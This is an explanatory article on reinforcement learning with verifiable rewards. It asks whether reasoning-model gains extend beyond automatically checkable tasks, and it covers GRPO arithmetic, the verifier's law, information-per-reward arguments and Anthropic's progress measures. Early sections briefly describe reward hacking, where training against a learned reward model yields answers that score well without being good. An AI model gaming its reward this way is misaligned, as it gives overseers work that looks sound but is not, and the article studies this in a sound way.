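# Whether reasoning-model gains are concentrated in tasks that can be checked automatically

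## How automatic checks are used to train reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Since 2024, developers have trained these models largely on problems whose answers a computer program can mark right or wrong, especially in mathematics and programming, and scores on those problems have risen steeply. Much of the work people want from AI can't be marked this way, because no program can reliably tell a good essay from a mediocre one or a sound business strategy from an unsound one. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement extends to such work, and their disagreement depends on details of the training method, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

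### Pretraining, imitation and human preferences

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a huge body of text well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but often fails to answer a question directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base model for its R1 reasoning model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

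Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to imitate them. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that, for reasoning, the examples limit what the model can achieve, and that solutions written by people tend to leave out the checking and reflection that would be most useful to learn from.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model produces an output, the output receives a score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. RLHF can be used for any kind of text, including essays. But a reward model only approximates human judgement, and long training against it tends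 to produce answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models when training on mathematics and code.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training methods as RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic correctness check, called the verifier. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the simplest verifier as a deterministic function that returns 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in an agreed place, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests.

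Training repeats one loop. The system takes a problem and samples several answers from the current model, which differ because the model draws its tokens at random. The verifier scores each answer. The training algorithm then changes the parameters slightly, so that the better-scoring answers, together with all the reasoning that led up to them, become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. The quantity that this loop pushes upward is the expected reward:

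J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is an answer sampled from the model with parameters θ, and r is the verifier's score. When scores are 0 or 1, J is the model's average chance of getting a training problem right on one try. Many runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

In this basic form, the verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a careful derivation. But it can score answers in large numbers because no person has to read them. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million scored answers.

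### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the problem was for the model. Training algorithms therefore convert each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the other answers to the same problem supply the expectation. For answer i in a group:

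Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of answer i receives the advantage Aᵢ. A positive value raises the probability of those tokens and a negative value lowers it. The algorithm clips the change to keep each step small. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other answers to the same problem.

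Suppose the model answers one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other splits of the eight give other values:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation |
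|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on a problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers multiplied by the contrast between the group's correct and incorrect answers. The standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct, so that is when the contrast gets the most weight.

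When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, even though the failed attempts might show a human tutor a good deal about where it goes wrong. Every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula becomes 0/0; standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The same happens when all eight answers are correct, though the model then has less left to learn.

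Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight samples would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that all eight samples fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, which reduces waste, but they require more computation.

Developers have tried several fixes. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. When its developers added this step to their other changes in training a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 42% to 50%. However, discarding groups doesn't help with the hardest problems,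 and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. *EmoGavel* (2026) instead adds the known correct answer to an all-wrong group, which gives the model a correct example to learn from but brings some imitation back into training.

It is harder to say how much the lost signal hurts performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct sample and the model's performance. But a weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation cannot show that missing signal caused the weakness. Problems with no correct sample also add to a broader suspicion about RLVR. If training can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces, it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k,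 the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### The first reasoning models

When GRPO was introduced in February 2024, it used a learned reward model to score answers. That September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of intermediate steps productively. With one sample per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. In a separate OpenAI test, people compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, and preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks. The announcement left out the training recipe, so most of what outsiders know about the method comes from open models.

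The term RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a paper published in November 2024 that gives a complete recipe for training an open model. The paper presents RLVR as a simplified form of earlier work that used answer matching or the results of running code to improve models. The recipe uses PPO for RLVR, as a final stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Using the verifier's scores alone worked better than adding a reward model's scores to them.

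DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It had trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the answers grew longer and included more checking and more changes of approach. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, with fine-tuning on both reasoning and general examples and a last round of reinforcement learning that used reward models for general requests. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought R1 might have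 inspired almost all the reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 up to that point.

### Grades of checkability

Between a sum and a business strategy lie many kinds of task that a program can check in part, or check with help.

| What there is to check against | Examples | What can supply the reward |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer or a set of tests | A contest problem with a numerical answer; code that must pass tests; a reply that must stay under 100 words | A program with fixed rules |
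| A reference answer to a free-form question | A history or medical question whose known answer has many possible wordings; a software fix where the original programmers' fix exists | A text comparison, or a language model that judges whether two answers agree |
| Criteria, but no single right answer | An essay; a lesson plan; advice to a customer | A person or a model that scores against the criteria |
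| Only a delayed or contested judgement | A business strategy; a choice of research direction; a policy recommendation | Nothing reliable at the time of training |

How easily a task can be checked automatically depends on how it is posed as well as on its subject. *DAPO* found that mathematical answers come in too many formats for simple rules to parse, so it used a language model to rewrite questions to have integer answers. For example, a question whose answer was (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c. The resulting training set had 17,000 problems. Software repair is open-ended, but it can also be scored by rule. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which rewards a proposed fix by comparing it with the one the programmers adopted, although an equally good fix that took a different approach could score badly.

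Tasks outside mathematics can therefore be easy to check. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR contained no mathematics; they set constraints on a reply that a small program could confirm. *EmoGavel* applies RLVR to preferences about emotion, which is possible because its data include a correct preference for each prompt. Some mathematical work, such as deciding which conjecture deserves a year's effort, is hard to check. An experiment that trains a model on algebra and then tests it on a chemistry or law exam with an answer key can show that gains extend to other subjects, but not whether they extend to tasks without a key. Most published tests of "other domains" have an answer key.

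Writing is the usual example of a task that simple checks can't grade. *Writing-Zero* (2025) calls it non-verifiable in its title, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable rewards for it are hard to build. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training round, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

These grades matter to anyone who has to supervise AI systems. When a program can check the output, people can catch many errors with little effort, however capable the model is. Otherwise a person has to judge the work, and mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. If models are improving fast at tasks that no program can check, supervisors may soon face plans and arguments that they cannot assess unaided. If the improvement is slow, a model's strategic advice deserves much less trust than its mathematics,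 even when the advice is fluent. The sensible precautions differ between the two cases, and a supervisor cannot tell from an AIME score which one applies.

### Speed, transfer and ceilings

Arguments about reasoning models often mix up three questions that need different evidence. One is whether progress has been faster on checkable tasks than on hard-to-check ones. Answering it requires measuring progress on both kinds of task over the same period. OpenAI's comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o provides a little of this evidence. A difference in speed would not by itself show the cause, because developers change data, model sizes and other training stages at the same time.

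To test whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training, with everything else held fixed. Lambert and colleagues made comparisons of this type and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised scores on the tests it targeted but did not necessarily raise the average across all their evaluations.

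R1 shows that these two questions can have very different answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for successive versions of the model on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which a language model judges replies to open-ended requests. During the reinforcement learning stage aimed at reasoning, the AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final round, which added preference-based rewards, then raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Most of the gains on open-ended requests therefore came with a different reward, though someone who looked only at the finished model might credit them to transfer from mathematics. Even those gains need some discounting, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's judging format to produce the training data for its helpfulness reward model, so R1 had in effect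 been trained for that style of judge.

It is still unclear whether hard-to-check tasks have a lower ceiling. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people wherever a verifier can evaluate the result, and warns that a lack of feedback may hold back progress elsewhere. In *What is RLVR?*, an online reference book from 2026, Kyars states as a rule that the more verifiable a task is, the more developers can improve it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Both are forecasts, and neither measures where progress would stop. Slow progress so far could be explained by a low ceiling, but equally well by developers having spent most of their effort on mathematics and code. Even if gains on checkable tasks failed to transfer to writing, that would not establish a low ceiling, because a developer who found a good enough reward for essays could train on essays directly.

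## The view that gains follow what can be checked and repeated

Kyars's rule about verifiability closely resembles one that the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a finished grid is quick to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years.

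### The verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: it takes a few seconds to check a solution.
3. Scalable checking: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
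5. Continuous reward: the scores rank solutions from better to worse.

Answers to a contest problem with a numerical solution can be checked objectively, quickly, in large numbers and with little noise. An essay has no agreed standard of quality, and its grades are probably noisy. If a person has to read it, checking is also slow and hard to scale. Wei argues that the properties that make a task easy to check matter because they let developers make many updates to a model, each with a lot of signal. Developers can also give a task more of these properties by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, much as *DAPO* did by rewriting questions to have integer answers.

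Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve shows how far guessing and checking can go, but as Wei notes, it provides little evidence about transfer to other problems, because its users care only about the one they give it.

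Wei also observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is limited because, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show that models have done worse on them. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is hard to refute, since anyone can explain a failure by saying that the task was impossible.

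### Practice that can be repeated

Four months later, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, emphasised practice in *Verifiability*. He argued that programmers in the 1980s could automate work such as bookkeeping because they could specify every step, whereas developers of neural networks can automate what they can verify, provided the model has somewhere to practise. The practice environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

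Karpathy writes that if a task doesn't meet these conditions, progress has to come from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", or from weaker methods such as imitation. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense.

Karpathy has since given more weight to what labs choose to train on. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying in a 2026 talk that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". As an example, he said GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because of what had gone into the training data. Fast progress in mathematics and code could therefore instead be due to developers' heavy investment in them, though developers may have chosen those subjects because they are easy to check.

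### Computer use as a test case

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that even a perfectly checkable task may be hard to train on. It must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Coding is grindable because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a piece of software with a missing feature and have a different agent try to add the feature to each copy.

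Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications as a person would. Success is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered. Yet Patel thinks progress has been much slower than in coding, partly because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for models to practise on, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build faithful copies themselves.

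Karpathy's criteria "resettable" and "efficient" already cover much of this, but Patel adds a reason why repetition matters so much. He estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as a person does. In another essay, he says that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and rubrics. If a model could learn a checkout page from a single visit, as people do, a blocked website would hardly matter.

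METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that computer use started further behind rather than progressing more slowly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but they were growing at similar rates, about two years behind. METR warns that the figure for its main computer-use benchmark, OSWorld, is very uncertain. It also notes that OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, which is a rival explanation for the low scores. Patel accepts that other causes contribute, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

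More recent results complicate this view. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the older benchmark, whose tasks are short. It fully completed only 20.6% of 108 new workflows, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The developers had to host their own versions of 31 websites for these workflows, because live sites block bots, change their layouts and keep histories that no one can reproduce. This is the obstacle Patel describes. But the agents handled individual clicks well and failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. More practice on cloned websites might fix those faults, or they might occur in any long task.

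Scores have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the new model on an offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol; both scores include partial credit. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a full-completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so the result is only loosely comparable with the earlier 20.6%. The improvement fits Patel's expectation, but neither source shows that practice on copied websites caused it.

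### Work that happens only once

Patel argues that no copy is possible for some skills, such as building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election. To train in these skills, a model would have to act in the real world, and the result might not arrive for months or years.

Most of these results are easy to check once they arrive. An election has an official count, and a trading day has a profit or a loss. A model can write a thousand versions of an essay overnight, but no program can reliably identify the best one. The two kinds of task are hard to train on for different reasons, so a better judge of quality would help with essays but not with elections.

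A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a single election campaign, because in a group of one the reward equals the group's mean and the advantage is zero. Other algorithms could learn something from the result, but they still couldn't identify which of ten thousand decisions had won or lost the election. As Patel points out, that would require rerunning the campaign many times with different choices.

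METR's comparison gives this view a little support from the physical world. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with every 2 to 6 months in software and reasoning. But METR had to use an entirely different method for the driving data, and self-driving cars differ from chatbots in many ways besides how often they can repeat a task in training.

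### How much information a score carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single score.

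That score carries one bit at most, and less if the result was predictable. In an earlier essay on the same problem, Patel gives the formula for a model that succeeds with probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this comes to 1 bit. At p = 0.05 it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits. Suppose that pretraining offers 3 bits per token and that each reinforcement-learning attempt gets one right-or-wrong score. The same number of tokens then yields very different amounts of information:

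| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Most the score can carry | Pretraining on as many tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 bit | 30,000 bits | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.29 bits | 30,000 bits | about 105,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 bit | 3,000,000 bits | 3,000,000 |

Ord thinks a million tokens is a reasonable guess for the long software tasks developers now want to train on. The gap therefore widens as tasks get longer.

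R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored answers could have carried at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining offered about 5.5 terabytes of information. Despite the much smaller amount of information in the scores, R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold.

Ord calls these figures ceilings on what a model could learn, so the amount it actually learns may be lower. Many of the bits in pretraining concern things of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Partial credit could also raise the information per attempt.

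*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) builds a fuller explanation on this difference in value. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to a task such as solving a contest problem, whereas every bit of the reward is relevant. A few bits of reward can therefore change performance quickly, sometimes within ten training steps, if the base model is already close to being able to do the task, but they could never teach a model language from scratch.

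### From scarce feedback to narrow skill

Ord's best guess is that scarce feedback makes a model's gains narrower. Even when a developer pretrained a model with a few subjects in mind, the model also learned about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other things. A better score on one benchmark therefore tended to go with improvements that nobody had tested for. Reinforcement learning gives the model information only about the tasks that developers chose. Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. The comparison is imperfect because those agents had no pretraining.

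Patel suggests that training can favor shortcuts because a right-or-wrong check rewards a correct answer equally whether the model used careful general reasoning or matched the problem to a familiar type. If the model uses the shortcut more often, training reinforces it, and general reasoning becomes rarer still. Patel thinks this may be why models that excel in coding competitions also leave foreseeable bugs in real software.

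Beren agrees that the gains are narrow but attributes this to the choice of training tasks. On this account, pretraining doesn't generalize far either, and only seems to because ordinary text contains a huge variety of tasks. If Ord is right, richer feedback on each attempt should help broaden what models learn, while Beren's explanation implies that developers need to train on a wider range of tasks.

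Neither account proves that the gains must stay narrow. The number of bits in a model's scores limits how much it can learn from them, but not where it can use what it learns. A habit of checking one's work, such as R1-Zero developed, takes few bits to reinforce and could be as useful in a legal memo as in algebra, but only experiments can show whether it carries over.

### Improvement without direct training

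The view best explains where models are easy to train. It gives less support to the much bolder claim that models will not improve at tasks developers can't train them on directly. Karpathy leaves room for generalization, and Patel calls its extent an open empirical question. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn on the spot. If they are right, a model that had never practised on an election could still give a candidate excellent advice.

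Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that training models on particular skills will pay off fully. Patel points to the companies that now sell environments for teaching models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and asks why anyone close to a human-like learner would need them. This is suggestive at best, because direct practice may be the most efficient way to get good at Excel, even for a model that would have picked up much of the skill from other training.

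He also doesn't think progress will be limited to tasks that can be checked. He expects that by the end of 2027 models may learn from the work they do for users, perhaps with no more feedback than a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of a week. Training on checkable tasks would still matter, because it would make the models competent enough for people to give them that work.

A task can also become checkable as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post from 2026, describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment in code. Each model had three attempts, and a correct version had to meet 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as pass or fail, but the models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that a verifier could hardly have distinguished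 better ones from worse, and in 2023 the task might well have looked unsuitable for RLVR. Judging a model's research ideas only by whether they are good enough to use could hide the same kind of gradual progress. But this was a single, mostly programming task, for which one person could list what a correct answer had to contain, and there is no agreed list of that kind for choosing a research direction.

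## The view that gains spread to work that no program can score

AI companies are betting that training models on varied checkable tasks will also improve their work on tasks that nobody can score automatically. If they are right, a model could write a better legal brief because it had practised fixing software, even though no one had ever rewarded it for writing one.

### The bet on variety

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He explained the reasoning in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, by comparing reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things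 nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds training environments for the same reason it gathers varied text, which is to get a model that generalizes rather than to cover every skill.

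An essay may be too different from a repaired program for the comparison with GPT-2 to hold. Any text can be used for pretraining, because the next word is always there to check the prediction against, so GPT-2 could learn from essays and arguments as easily as from recipes. RLVR needs a verifier, so a developer could build ten thousand environments without including one in which quality is a matter of judgement. Amodei also counts subjective rewards, such as those in RLHF, as part of the training method. This makes the prediction that gains will spread more likely to come true but harder to test, because better essays could come from either kind of reward.

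When Patel suggested that so much emphasis on verification showed a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei disagreed: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no figures in that exchange. A little later he mentioned that models write fairly good comments on code, a task very close to coding itself. He put the chance of AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects models to have mastered the checkable tasks and improved at many, but not all, of the others.

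### How a habit could carry over

Practice on checkable tasks might improve work that no program can score by reinforcing general habits. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful answer, including those in which the model made a plan, noticed a failed test or reread the instructions. Rereading the instructions helps in almost every environment, so thousands of environments should reinforce it, while knowing one software library helps only in the environments that use it. With enough variety, training could therefore strengthen general habits more than tricks that work on a single task.

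Patel doubts that this will be enough, but gives the supporters' answer to the objection that models learn very slowly in training. They argue that how quickly a model learns within a session matters more, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A new employee may take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of documents and conversations in its context (the text it can take into account at one time), it might learn the job without any change to its parameters.

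Some general habits may help only when the model has a way to check its work. Failed tests and crashes reveal many of a coding agent's mistakes. A weak argument in a policy memo produces no error message, so the model has to detect the weakness before a habit of fixing mistakes can help. Persistence can even do harm when nothing signals a lack of progress, since a model might spend weeks refining a research idea it should have dropped on the first day.

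### Anthropic's "same curve"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), offers figures from the company's own work. It says that every capability Anthropic can measure has "so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that the curve has not yet bent.

Anthropic's claim is about the general shape of progress, and it does not fit one equation to all the measures. For code quality, it relies largely on staff opinion. Many employees, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the time of publication. For open-ended work, Anthropic has two numerical measures.

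One measure is the success rate of Anthropic staff's sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In the most open-ended sessions, where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

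The other measure is how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate a problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. Several Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work before the detour. A separate Claude model, given the rest of the session, then judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

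### What the two measures leave open

Because Claude was the judge in both cases, it might have favored suggestions that resembled its own. Anthropic tested for this on another 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favoring Claude. But Anthropic gives no trend across models for these moments, and newer models may have become better at wording suggestions persuasively. Anthropic reports no such test for the session success rate, although it says staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often over the past year.

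The way Anthropic chose the 129 moments also matters. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a choice already known to be poor, so a 64% win rate does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A rough calculation shows how far from parity it might be. Let q be the share of moments at which researchers take a detour, and suppose that all other moments resemble the 127 strong ones:

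Model's overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68, which means researchers would have to go wrong at about two-thirds of all moments for the model's suggestions to win half the time. The true figure could differ substantially, because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20% is not specific to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like and uses the researchers' choices mainly as a fixed standard for comparing models over time. The selection is less of a problem for that comparison, but the sample is small. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins. If the samples were independent, the margin of error on the 13-point rise would be about 12 points either way, but it may be smaller because both models were tested on the same moments.

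A more basic problem is that an open-ended task can still have an outcome that is easy to check. The engineer whose training jobs were crashing didn't know the cause, but anyone could see when the crashes stopped. Claude could test each setting as it went, much as it would in training. The judge in the other measure could also often see which line of investigation had solved the problem. Both measures therefore show progress at finding a way to reach a result that is easy to recognize. Such tasks extend well beyond contest problems and include a lot of engineering, but the measures are much weaker evidence of progress on tasks like business strategy, where experts may disagree even about the finished product.

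It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how badly they predict text before any reinforcement learning. The loss has fallen over time, and Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Better pretraining could therefore explain part of the improvement on open-ended tasks.

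### The gap in research taste

Anthropic itself reports "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. The company says people still have the advantage in research taste, which includes choosing problems that matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end.

Claude does far better when someone else has set the goal. In one recurring test, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed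 23%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing problems matters most in research. They respond that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Toby Ord disagrees with this picture. An introduction to his interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "Assuming AI research is just hill-climbing" as a common mistake. Hill-climbing means making repeated small changes and keeping those that improve a score. Even if Favaro and Clark are right, their argument shows only that AI research could speed up while models still had poor taste.

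They also suggest that models may eventually acquire taste, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The joke example is a fair precedent for progress on a hard-to-check task, but it does not show that training on checkable tasks caused that progress. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems, and it accepts that more computing power and data may not be enough.

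### Ord's lower plateau

In June 2026, Ord replied to Anthropic's claim. He guessed that some of the improvement on checkable tasks transfers to other work, but that other work improves notably less and may level off at a lower point. This is close to the outcome Amodei describes if progress falls short.

Similar curves so far would not refute Ord, because growth towards a low ceiling can at first look almost the same as growth towards a high one. Suppose that two abilities both start at 2 points on some scale and at first nearly double in each period. Both follow an S-curve, but one levels off at 100 points and the other at 50:

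| Periods elapsed | Ability with a ceiling of 100 | Ability with a ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 36.4 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 45.7 |

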